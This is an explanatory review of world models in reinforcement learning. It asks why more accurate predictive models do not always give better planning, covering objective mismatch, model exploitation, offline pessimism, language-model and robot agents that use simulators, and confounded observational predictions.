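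The potential gain is probably largest for an agent like Dreamer 4 that cannot practise in the real environment. Training such an agent in a perfect model would be equivalent to training it in the game itself, which OpenAI did with an earlier Minecraft agent called VPT. After copying recorded play, VPT occasionally made a wooden pickaxe. According to Hafner and colleagues, a further 194,000 hours of practice in the real game produced an agent that obtained diamonds and made diamond pickaxes. VPT and Dreamer 4 differ too much in data and design for a direct comparison, but VPT's progress suggests that an agent trained on recorded data has far more to gain from an accurate simulator than the agents in Palenicek and colleagues' experiments did.

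## Why can a model with lower prediction error plan worse?

Palenicek and colleagues' agents gained little from a perfect model. In other experiments, agents have done worse after their models improved. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers usually train a model to assign high probability to the observed next states, then use it to earn reward, but the training does not connect the two objectives.

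Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running body. They compared each model's likelihood score with the reward its planner earned. When they scored the models on recordings of expert control, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. When the test data covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend. On the pole task, the reward earned with some models peaked and then declined during training, while the models' validation error was still slowly falling.

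They then took a model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for weights that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, changing only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can have a high likelihood and still lead to bad plans, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

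As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Wei and colleagues surveyed the proposed remedies in 2023. In more recent experiments, researchers have studied why the mismatch occurs. The errors may affect variables that matter for planning, occur in states missing from the training data, or grow over longer horizons than the test covered.

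### Error in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of where errors fall in a grid experiment in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door. They built 48 models by combining eight levels of noise in the six numbers that matter to the task with six levels of noise in the six that don't. They also trained seven neural networks. For all 55 models, they measured the total error and the *decision-relevant error*, which counts only the six relevant numbers and weights each according to how much a change in it alters the best achievable return.

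The rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, whereas it would be −1 if models with lower error always planned better. For decision-relevant error, it was −0.84. The two models with almost the same total error succeeded 97 and 37 percent of the time, and the better planner had noise only in the irrelevant numbers.

Part of this result is built into the design. The planner uses only the relevant numbers, so noise in the others could not affect its choices. The weak correlation for total error also depends partly on how much of that noise the experimenters added. The experiment shows that the location of an error can matter far more than its size, but it does not show how often this happens in models trained for real use.

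Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, two models both succeeded 97 percent of the time on the original task. When the task was changed so that colour determined the right goal, the model with noise in the colour fell to 82 percent despite having slightly lower total error, while the other stayed at 97. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the rankings, although the two models had been tied on the original task.

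A single mistake can also make planning fail without raising the average error much. One of the networks learned from random movements, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, this network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key". The true value was 1, and the door needed at least 0.5 to open. The door therefore stayed shut in the network's simulations, and the agent never reached the goal. Because pickups are so rare, the mistake barely affected the average, and the network's total error was no higher than that of models that succeeded 97 percent of the time.

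### States outside the training data

A planner simulates actions that nobody took when the data were recorded, so it can query the model about states that the data lack. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves that if the planner visits only states that occur in the data, and visits each at most 20 times as often as the data do, the model's mean squared error on the planner's queries is at most 20 times its error on the data. No such bound exists if the planner can reach even one kind of state that is missing from the data.

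In the accompanying experiment, the researchers trained the same model three times on an object-pushing task, each time from different random starting weights. Validation error ranged only from 0.0089 to 0.0103, but the success rate ranged from 78 to 92 percent. Across all their runs, which covered two tasks and two training methods, validation error had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with success. When they measured how well the predictions matched reality on the states the planner could reach, the correlation was 0.62.

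This evidence is weak because each setting had only three training runs, and one poorly performing run accounts for much of the spread. The validation errors were also too close together to explain much of the variation in success, whatever the true relationship between error and success. The experiment shows that something other than validation error caused a 14-point spread, but not what a large fall in validation error would do.

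Search makes the problem worse, because a planner looks for high predicted returns and will find some of them where the model is wrong (*model exploitation*). Suppose one plan is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. The model's estimate for the good plan is correct, but its estimate for each worthless plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest estimate among 10 worthless plans will be 0.77, among 100 it will be 1.25, and among 1,000 it will be 1.62. A planner that searches more widely is therefore more likely to choose a worthless plan. If the errors are half as large, the highest estimate among 1,000 worthless plans will average only 0.81, and the planner will usually choose the good one.

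Overestimates of a plan's merit cause most of the harm, because they can mislead the planner on any of the thousands of bad plans, while an underestimate does harm only if it falls on the best plan or one nearly as good. If the model undervalues a bad plan, the planner is only less likely to choose it. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* claims that only overestimates affect the outcome. This is too strong, because its own inequality limits regret to at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best plan plus the largest amount by which it overvalues any plan.

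### Pessimism and ensembles

Exploitation is most dangerous for an agent that learns only from recorded data, because it cannot discover an overestimate by trying the plan. The usual defence is *pessimism*, which subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, engineers often train an *ensemble*, several copies of the model that start from different random weights. The copies' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce.

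The robot's recordings contain no drives across the wet patch, so one copy of the model might predict a 0.1 chance of getting stuck there and another 0.9. The penalty for this disagreement would make the robot drive around the patch. If the patch were safe, the robot would miss the shortcut because of its pessimism. A more accurate model should therefore help a pessimistic agent, because smaller penalties let it use more of the model's predictions.

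Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite when they replaced the learned model in methods of this kind with the true dynamics and left everything else the same. With a perfect model, the methods failed completely on most of the tasks.

The cause was how these methods train the policy. They run the model for only a few steps from each recorded state to keep errors from accumulating, so some states can be reached only on the last step. The critic uses its estimates for those states to update the values of earlier ones, but it never updates the estimates themselves, so they can be wrong by any amount. The policy learns to reach the states whose values happen to be too high, and the inflated values spread to earlier states. In the runs that Sims and colleagues examined, the agent's value estimates implied rewards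 of about 100 million per step, but the rewards it received in the model were always below 10.

With a learned model, the uncertainty penalty happened to keep the critic's value estimates from growing too high. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanished and the estimates grew too high. The old methods had depended on the flaws in their models, and the planner had to improve before it could use a better model. Sims and colleagues propose being pessimistic about the critic's value estimates instead of penalizing model uncertainty, and their agent continued to work with the true dynamics.

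### Longer horizons

A model that is more accurate over one step can be less accurate over twenty, because models differ in how fast their errors grow. Suppose model A adds an error of 0.1 at each step and carries earlier errors forward unchanged. Model B adds only 0.05 but enlarges the existing error by 20 percent at each step.

| Steps predicted | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
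| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 9.33 |

B has the lower one-step error and is also more accurate for a planner that looks five steps ahead, but A is more accurate for one that looks ten steps ahead. Wang and colleagues observed the effect of growing errors in their grid, where noise in the relevant numbers did more harm the further ahead the planner searched. Noise in the irrelevant numbers did no harm at any depth.

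The reproduction study of LeWorldModel reports the most striking reversal in trained models. The task is to move a point through two rooms joined by a door. The table gives one-step error as a fraction of the error from predicting no movement. Goals are points that recorded trajectories reached 25 or 100 steps after the start.

| One-step error | Frames of context | Success, near goals | Success, distant goals, 50 steps allowed | Success, distant goals, 150 steps allowed | Final distance from distant goals, 50 steps |
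|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

On average, the two more accurate models finished farther from distant goals than random actions did. They still reached some of those goals within 50 steps, which random actions never did. When they failed, they usually traveled too far. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the study didn't test this.

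According to the study, the difference in context length could explain the result instead. Each result also comes from a single training run and 50 episodes.

The planner simulated 25 steps ahead whether the goal was near or far, so errors had the same number of steps to grow in both tests and are not an obvious explanation either. When the goal was distant, though, the planner often had to choose among plans that could not reach it, based on how close to the goal each plan seemed to end. Perhaps the more accurate models gave misleading distances in those cases, which would be a fault in how the planner scores plans and not in the predictions.

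### Finding the stage that fails

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can distinguish three causes of planning failure. The planners it studies encode images as points in a latent space, predict where each plan will lead, and prefer plans that end near the encoded goal. They can fail because distances in the latent space don't match physical distances, because their predictions are wrong, or because better predictions don't lead to better actions once they search and replan.

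From each starting state, they executed 300 candidate plans in a simulator. They ranked the plans by how close the predicted endpoint was to the goal, then ranked them again using the real endpoint, passed through the same encoder. When LeWorldModel controlled a simulated arm, the rank correlation with the true physical ranking was 0.464 for predicted endpoints and 0.975 for real ones. The encoder had kept the information needed to rank the plans, but prediction had lost it. When the task was pushing an object, replacing predicted endpoints with real ones raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.631.

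On a cube-moving task, the correlation was close to zero even with the real endpoints, for LeWorldModel and for four other kinds of model, so a perfect predictor would not have helped to rank those plans. LeWorldModel still succeeded about 74 percent of the time on this task in ordinary planning. The 300 candidates came from the final round of a planner's search, when most of the obviously bad plans had probably been eliminated.

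Min and colleagues also divided prediction error into two parts. Let pⱼ be the predicted endpoint of plan j and zⱼ the real one, with p̄ and z̄ their averages over all the plans. Then

average of |pⱼ − zⱼ|² = |p̄ − z̄|² + average of |(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)|².

The term |p̄ − z̄|² measures the error that all plans share, and the rest is error in the differences between plans. Shared error was the larger part in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences gave better rankings and better selected plans than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

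Shared error can still make a worse plan look better. If the goal is at 10 on a line and two plans would end at 8 and 13, the plan that ends at 8 is better. But if the model places both endpoints 3 too low, at 5 and 10, the worse plan appears to reach the goal exactly. In a separate test in which LeWorldModel executed the selected plans, correcting the shared error helped more than correcting the rest of the error on two tasks. Min and colleagues therefore offer no general rule about which part to correct.

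Training can lower the error without usefully improving either part. Suppose the predicted differences between plans point only roughly in the right direction, with a cosine of 0.5 to the real differences. If they are as large as the real ones, their squared error is the same as if the model had predicted no differences at all. Halving their size cuts that error by a quarter without making their direction more accurate. Something like this happened when Min and colleagues continued training LeWorldModel on the pushing task. Over long predictions, the size of the predicted differences fell from 71 to 25 percent of the real size, with no clear improvement in direction.

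In an extreme case, the encoder collapses: it places all images close together, which makes the next encoded image trivial to predict. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps encoded images spread out. Removing that term cut the prediction error more than 10,000-fold, but success fell from 92 to 2 percent on the pushing task and also fell on the other three. A latent model's error depends on a scale that the model learns, so comparing such errors between models can be meaningless.

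### Is the measure at fault?

People who defend the claim that better models make better planners can reply that the models in these experiments were not really more accurate. They only scored better on a measure that averaged over the wrong variables, states or horizon. For Wang and colleagues' 48 controlled models this is right, because decision-relevant error had a rank correlation of −0.98 with success. The reply is harder to sustain for the models they trained:

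| Training of the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20,000 examples | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Extra weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Irrelevant numbers left out | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| Ordinary, 12,000 examples | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

The model with the lowest decision-relevant error was the worst planner. Over several simulated steps, its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data. The measure did not capture this drift because it was calculated on recorded behaviour. Across all seven trained models, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, whereas a useful error measure should have a negative correlation. However, seven models are too few to rank the measures reliably.

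Some measures of prediction error may track planning success better than others, such as error on the states the planner reaches. The correlation of 0.62 in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* gives this some support. But in a study of 72 training runs, Min and colleagues improved several measures of how well models predict the differences between plans, and found no confirmed gain in success when the agents planned and acted. On the arm task, for example, one such error fell by 8 percent while success changed by −2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −8.1 to +3.5.

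In the experiment by Sims and colleagues, planners did much worse with a perfect model than with a flawed one. A perfect model is more accurate by any reasonable measure, so the result contradicts the strong claim that a more accurate model helps every planner. One could still argue that a sound planner would have gained from the better model, and the repaired method suggests that it at least need not do worse. That claim is much weaker, because it covers only planners that suit their models.

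### Can the claim be true by definition?

Defining accuracy as whatever helps planning would remove every exception to the claim that more accurate models plan better, but only by making the claim true by definition. We could no longer use it to predict which agent will do better, because we would have to run the agents to find out which model is more accurate.

Accuracy would also no longer be a property of the model. A 0.9 forecast that the robot will get stuck would be more accurate than a 0.3 forecast when the detour takes eight moves, but less accurate when it takes twelve, even though the forecasts and the floor are the same in both cases.

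A measure can take the task into account without being circular, as long as it can be computed without knowing how well the planner did. Decision-relevant error meets this condition, but the trained models show that it can give the wrong answer. The largest error in the value of any plan also meets the condition. Regret is at most twice this error, and this bound is a theorem rather than a definition because the two are different quantities.

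Both measures require knowledge of the task that a developer may not have. Wang and colleagues calculated their relevance weights from the exact solution to the grid, and the method failed when they tried to estimate the weights from data instead. Finding the largest value error requires the true value of every plan, and a developer who had those values could choose the best plan without a model.

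*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that even requiring only that a model put every pair of policies in the right order rules out almost every imperfect model. The paper calls a model exploitable if some policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model. If policies may change their behaviour over time, every model is exploitable unless it orders all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies have the same value in the model or in reality. The paper proves a similar result for large sets of policies that stay fixed over time. An exploitable model can still be useful, because a planner may never encounter the pairs that the model gets wrong. But requiring the right order for every pair cannot show which of two imperfect models is better, since both will usually fail.

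A developer who doesn't know which tasks or planners a model will be used with has to rely on general scores such as likelihood. Whether a model that scores better also leads to better planning has to be tested by experiment. The cases in this section show that better-scoring models can plan worse, but most come from constructed noise, deliberate attacks or a handful of training runs, so they give little idea of how often this happens.

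## Do language-model agents and robots gain from better world models?

Engineers designed MuZero and Dreamer around their world models. Language-model agents, which act by calling software tools or operating a browser, usually have no separate world model, and neither do many robot policies. Engineers can add one in four ways. During training, they can also teach the agent to predict the results of actions, or they can use a world model to generate practice data. When the agent acts, a world model can score the actions the agent proposes, or serve as a tool the agent can choose to call. MuZero's search automatically turns predictions into decisions. In these newer setups, something else has to do this, often a language model that reads a prediction and decides what follows from it.

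### Prediction as part of training

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer requests by writing function calls, such as a call that books a flight. Their method, DyMo (short for dynamics modelling), also trains the model to predict the message the software will return after a call. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

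| Training | Without state prediction | With state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 66.5 | 73.9 |
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 86.7 |

In the first row, most of the gain came from questions where no available tool was suitable, so the right answer was to make no call. Success on those questions rose from 58 to 76 percent. After reinforcement learning, the gain came mainly from writing calls correctly.

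The world model here is very simple. The returned messages fall into two groups, pass and error, so the model in effect forecasts whether a call will pass the benchmark's check. After supervised training it was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. The examples for this task came from logs of earlier runs on the same benchmark, so the extra training may also have taught the model something about the test questions. Guo and colleagues compared training with and without prediction, but did not compare more accurate predictors with less accurate ones.

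The trained model can choose between calls by writing several candidates, forecasting the result of each, and submitting the one most likely to pass. With 64 candidates, success was 88.4 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when the model gave its most probable answer, a difference of about a dozen questions on a test of 683. The forecasts were more useful for deciding when to decline a request. When the model made a call only if a candidate's forecast probability of passing was above 0.92, about 94.5 percent of its calls were correct. With 64 candidates, it declined 13 percent of requests.

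Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, used a world model to train an agent that browses the web. An agent that trains on its own successful attempts eventually stops improving, and they attribute this partly to its repeating familiar routes. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model Llama 3.3 to act and another to predict the text of the next page from the current page and an action. The agent then practised on pages generated by the second copy instead of on the web, and trained on the attempts that a language model judged successful. This resembles Dreamer 4's imagination training, except that the agent imitates successful attempts instead of learning from a critic's estimates.

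The agent also uses the same world model to look ahead when it works on the real web. The model simulates several steps after each candidate action, and a language model scores each simulated path as wrong, on track or complete. Fang and colleagues report a 10 percent improvement over an earlier self-improving agent.

More accurate predictions might help look-ahead much more than training. In look-ahead, an unrealistic page can lead directly to a bad choice. Fang and colleagues argue that unrealistic pages do little harm in training, because the agent is learning to respond flexibly and not to predict websites. If they are right, a model that invents varied pages could be a better training environment than one that predicts real pages accurately. This must have some limit, since an agent that practises on a site where the wrong button works will learn to press it.

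### Scoring the agent's candidate actions

Language models can often predict how software will respond to an action, but they are less reliable at planning a long task in a particular program. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models. Given a page, an action and two possible next pages, the models picked the right one 77 to 86 percent of the time. When they wrote out a full procedure for a task, their plans agreed with the official instructions in only 50 to 65 percent of cases. With a relevant tutorial in the prompt, agreement rose to between 85 and 95 percent.

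R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, looks up tutorials before it predicts. The agent proposes several actions, and the world model uses the tutorials to simulate a few steps after each one and ranks the outcomes. The same language model serves as both agent and world model. Mei and colleagues compared R-WoM with WebDreamer, an earlier method whose simulations use only what the language model learned in training, and with an agent that uses the tutorials but simulates nothing.

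The table shows success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs. These tasks have no official tutorials, so Mei and colleagues had a language model write tutorials from recordings of other tasks.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 32.25% | 35.82% | 45.83% |
| Tutorials only | 33.36% | 36.93% | 46.11% |
| World model without tutorials (WebDreamer) | 30.86% | 34.43% | 46.35% |
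| World model with tutorials (R-WoM) | 35.71% | 39.28% | 49.29% |

The world model without tutorials lowered success for the two older Claude models and raised it slightly for the newest. These differences are small, since a drop of 1.4 points is about four of the 276 OSWorld tasks without official tutorials. The world model with tutorials raised success by about 3.5 points for all three models. Tutorials alone added about one point or less, so most of the gain seems to come from using the tutorials to simulate.

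This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction accuracy, because R-WoM also ranks outcomes against one another, while WebDreamer scores each separately. Mei and colleagues came closer in another test, on tasks with official tutorials. They replaced the tutorials that R-WoM had retrieved with ones that people had picked as the most relevant, and success rose further. Giving the same world model better information improved the agent, as the average claim predicts, although they did not measure the simulations' accuracy in those runs.

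Tutorials also made longer simulations useful. WebDreamer's success stopped improving after two simulated steps, while R-WoM's improved up to three. Janner and colleagues' analysis of rollout length predicts this difference if the tutorials make the model more accurate.

Simulating at every step takes a lot of computation and is mostly unnecessary. Mei and colleagues built a version of R-WoM that runs the world model only when the agent is unsure and has proposed actions that really differ. This selective version ran the world model at most about a fifth as often as the full R-WoM and used less than half as many tokens. On tasks with official tutorials, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded 59.1 percent of the time without a world model, 67.8 percent with the full R-WoM and 66.4 percent with the selective version.

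### Leaving the choice to the agent

R-WoM follows a fixed procedure for using its predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent choose at each step whether to act or first try an action in a simulator. In one example, an agent trapped in a room simulates both breaking down the door and crawling through an air vent, learns that only the vent works, and then takes it.

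The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were perfect. Qian and colleagues tested nine models that can read images on four kinds of task: navigation, controlling a robot arm, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In the last two, a single wrong move can lose the game, so trying moves in a simulator first should be especially useful. The table shows the share of episodes in which each agent used the simulator at least once, and its average success rate without and with access to it.

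| Model | Episodes with simulation | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

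Access to perfect predictions lowered average success for six of the nine agents. Using the simulator more often did not help. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every episode and had the largest drop in success. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task. In individual cases, the simulator hurt more often than it helped. Agents repeated the same actions, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread what the simulation showed. GPT-4o helped sort the cases into these categories, so the explanations are less certain than the success rates.

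Part of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In the published procedure, simulated actions count toward the step limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real actions left. This would hurt agents most when they had to simulate every time.

GPT-5 did much better than its average in FrozenLake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent with the simulator. But every usage rate reported for that game is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each agent played only 64 games, so some of the 12-point gain could be chance.

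Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and let them request generated views from a video model. Only the two Llama models did so for more than a tenth of the questions, and average accuracy hardly changed. Switching to a stronger video model changed accuracy by at most one point, which they take as a sign that the quality of the simulator was not the main problem. But they ran this test with GPT-5, which had never requested a view, and GPT-5-mini, which had requested views for about 1 percent of the questions, so a better video model had almost no chance to make a difference. The four tasks with the exact simulator are much better evidence for their conclusion.

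Agents can partly learn to use a simulator. After training on 531 examples of successful use, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called the simulator more often and improved by 3 points in FrozenLake, but it did not improve on a set of image questions unlike those in its training. GPT-5 was the most capable model in the study, and later models may use simulators better.

### Visual world models in a closed loop

For robots and other agents that see through a camera, a world model can generate video of what each plan would lead to. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated such models by whether they help an agent finish its task. A policy proposes several plans, the world model generates the views that each would produce, and a scorer selects the plan to carry out. The agent then looks again and replans. The table gives results in simulated environments for one policy and one video model,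 SVD, before and after fine-tuning on examples of actions and the views that followed. The figures are success rates, except for question answering, where they are answer scores.

| Task | Policy alone | With SVD | With fine-tuned SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Exploring a building to answer a question | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
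| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5 | 44.0 | 46.5 |

The model helped with recognition and navigation, where it mainly had to predict how the view would change as the agent moved. It added little when a robot arm had to handle objects. The gain there was 2 points, or four of the 200 test episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view.

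Attractive video did not reliably lead to success. Zhang and colleagues measured image quality with two programs trained to match human preferences, and some high-scoring models helped the agent little. Success in the recognition task was more closely related to predictive accuracy, which they call controllability and measure by how closely a predicted view matches the real view after the same actions. The result therefore supports the claim that more accurate models help on average, provided that accuracy refers to the effects of the agent's actions and not to image quality.

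More fine-tuning data also helped. As the number of examples grew from 400 to 80,000, success at recognition rose from 56.8 to 61.0 percent with SVD and from 60.3 to 63.3 percent with Wan2.1, a larger model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding such data is more effective than switching to a newer video generator. But their fine-tuned models also received panoramic images. With an ordinary front view, fine-tuned SVD reached only 57.9 percent, about the same as the original model, so SVD seems to have needed both the fine-tuning data and the wider view to improve. Wan2.1 improved with the front view, from 58.3 percent before fine-tuning to 62.3 percent after.

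How an agent uses a model can matter more than these improvements to the model. When Zhang and colleagues raised the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11, recognition success with fine-tuned SVD rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. The benefit outweighed any increase in model exploitation, which wider search can cause. More simulation helped these agents but not those of Qian and colleagues, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used a fixed procedure to compare plans.

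The benefit also depended on the policy that made the proposals. On the robot-arm tasks, fine-tuned SVD raised the success rate of the policy in the table by 2 percentage points, but it raised a weaker policy's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 percent.

### Goals beyond the robot's imagination

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) examines what limits planning in a simulated robot arm. Its main world model predicts future states in the representation of V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder. Its planner, like LeWorldModel's, scores plans by how close they come to an image of the finished task. An expert needs 16 to 53 steps to complete these tasks. The table gives the success rate over 16 tasks, with 20 episodes per task.

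| How the robot plans | Steps imagined | Success |
|---|---|---|
| From the first image only | 5 | 23% |
| From the first image only | 30 | 36% |
| Replanning after every step | 5 | 30% |
| Replanning after every step | 30 | 52% |
| Replanning, with intermediate goals five steps ahead | 5 | 76% |

Imagining thirty steps took six times as much computation as imagining five. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave both replanning versions the same amount of computation, the thirty-step version still succeeded in 47 percent of episodes. Replanning also helped more with the longer horizon, adding 16 points instead of 7.

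A more accurate predictor did not solve the problem of planning for distant goals. Alrasheed and colleagues made the predictor 81 times larger, which lowered its prediction error. To test whether it could plan further ahead, they used it to rank an expert's next actions against 100 random alternatives, with targets at different distances. With five imagined steps, the larger predictor ranked the expert's actions reliably only up to the same distance as the smaller one.

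They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator. Simulating five steps ahead, the planner succeeded 92 percent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 percent when it was twenty steps away, compared with 40 percent for the learned model at that distance. No five-step plan can reach a target twenty steps away, and the distance remaining at the end of the plan is a poor measure of whether the plan is a good start. Sometimes the arm has to move away from the target first to position its gripper before grasping an object. Scoring plans by this distance might also explain LeWorldModel's failures at distant goals.

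Alrasheed and colleagues also attached their world model to a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. At each step the policy, π₀, proposed eight sequences of actions, and the world model selected the one it predicted would come closest to an intermediate goal. Success rose from 65 to 77 percent on the 16 tasks, and from 25 to 49 percent on new variants of familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of motion, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none of the policy's proposals were good. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the policy alone, so the gain depended on what the model had learned.

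### What perfect predictions would add

Alrasheed and colleagues also used the real simulator to choose among π₀'s proposals on seven of the tasks where π₀ had room to improve. The learned model had already achieved 82 percent of the simulator's gain, so better predictions could have added little. In Guo and colleagues' function-calling experiment, the candidates included at least one correct call for over 93 percent of requests. Perfect forecasts would have identified a correct call whenever there was one, so better forecasts could have added about 5 points to the 88 percent that the model reached. For distant robot goals, perfect prediction added one point. Most of Qian and colleagues' agents did worse with a perfect simulator than with none.

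Changing how the agent used its model often brought larger gains than improving the model did. With the same learned model and five-step horizon, giving the robot intermediate goals raised its success rate from 30 to 76 percent. In these studies, how the agent used the model limited the gain at least as much as the model's accuracy did.

The 46-point gain from intermediate goals probably overstates what a better connection can achieve, because the goals came from an expert's solution to the same episode and showed the planner how to do the task. The planner also needed a working model to use the goals. In an earlier test with the same kind of goals, a planner with an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8 percent of episodes.

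## Which gains in accuracy give a planner nothing?

Qian and colleagues' agents made poor use of perfect predictions, but a better planner could have done more with them, so their result doesn't identify a gain in accuracy that is useless to every planner. Stronger candidates include gains that are useless in principle and gains that are useless only until somebody improves another part of the agent.

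### Good predictions, bad advice

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, half are mildly ill, and a drug helps both groups. Doctors give the drug to every severely ill patient, which lowers their death rate from 60 to 40 percent. They never give it to mildly ill patients, 5 percent of whom die, though the drug would lower that rate to 2 percent.

An engineer trains two models on the hospital's records, which don't include severity. The cruder model ignores treatment and gives every patient a 22.5 percent chance of dying. The other gives patients who get the drug a 40 percent chance of dying and those who don't a 5 percent chance. Its Brier score on the records is better, at 0.144 against 0.174. But a planner that takes the difference between those two forecasts to be the drug's effect will withhold the drug from everyone.

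| Who gets the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Severe patients only (present practice) | 22.5% |
| Nobody | 32.5% |
| Everybody | 21.0% |

The cruder model gives the planner no reason to change anything, so the more accurate model costs ten lives in every hundred patients.

Its forecasts are correct, but they are *observational* predictions, which describe what happens to patients who get the drug under present practice. The planner needs *interventional* predictions, which describe what would happen if it gave the drug to a patient regardless of that practice. Statisticians write the first as P(death | drug) and the second as P(death | do(drug)). The two differ here because severity is a *confounder*, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

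More records of the same kind can't close the gap. The second model already has the best expected score that any model could get on them, since treatment reveals severity perfectly. Even recording severity would not be enough. The standard correction averages over the levels of severity s,

P(death | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(s) P(death | drug, s),

and it requires the death rate of mild patients who take the drug. The records contain no such patients. If doctors had sometimes departed from their rule, records that included severity would do, provided there were no other confounders. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would work even without recording severity, and would show 21 percent of patients dying with the drug and 32.5 percent without it.

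The gain in accuracy is useless in principle for choosing treatments as long as the hospital never varies its practice. It still helps an insurer forecast next year's deaths under the same practice, as expected from the proof that any better score helps some user.

### Agents that misread their own experience

An agent can make the hospital's mistake with data it has collected itself. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal chance. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Suppose the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from the actions alone, without representing which bear appeared, learns that going to the forest and hugging gives close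 to 1. Hugging every bear would actually give 0.25 on average, and even the best policy in the forest averages only 0.5. A planner using this model would go to the forest even if staying at home gave 0.6.

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and calculated exactly what a model would learn from unlimited data collected under each. The models were most over-optimistic when the data came from good policies. This was not estimation error, so larger data sets would not have helped.

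The problem arises only when the policy used information that the model lacks. A model avoids it by predicting each observation in full and basing the next prediction on that observation, provided the policy saw nothing else. MuZero's model is more prone to the problem because it predicts later rewards from only the present state and the actions, although Rezende and colleagues say that other features of MuZero reduce the harm.

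Their repair gives the model a variable through which the missing information influences the action, such as the action the agent intended to take. The agent also sometimes takes a different action at random, so that the data include cases where it did not do what it intended. When the task let the agent stay at home, search with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest, while search with the corrected model solved the task. The agent also earned less reward with the uncorrected model in a small version of Pac-Man.

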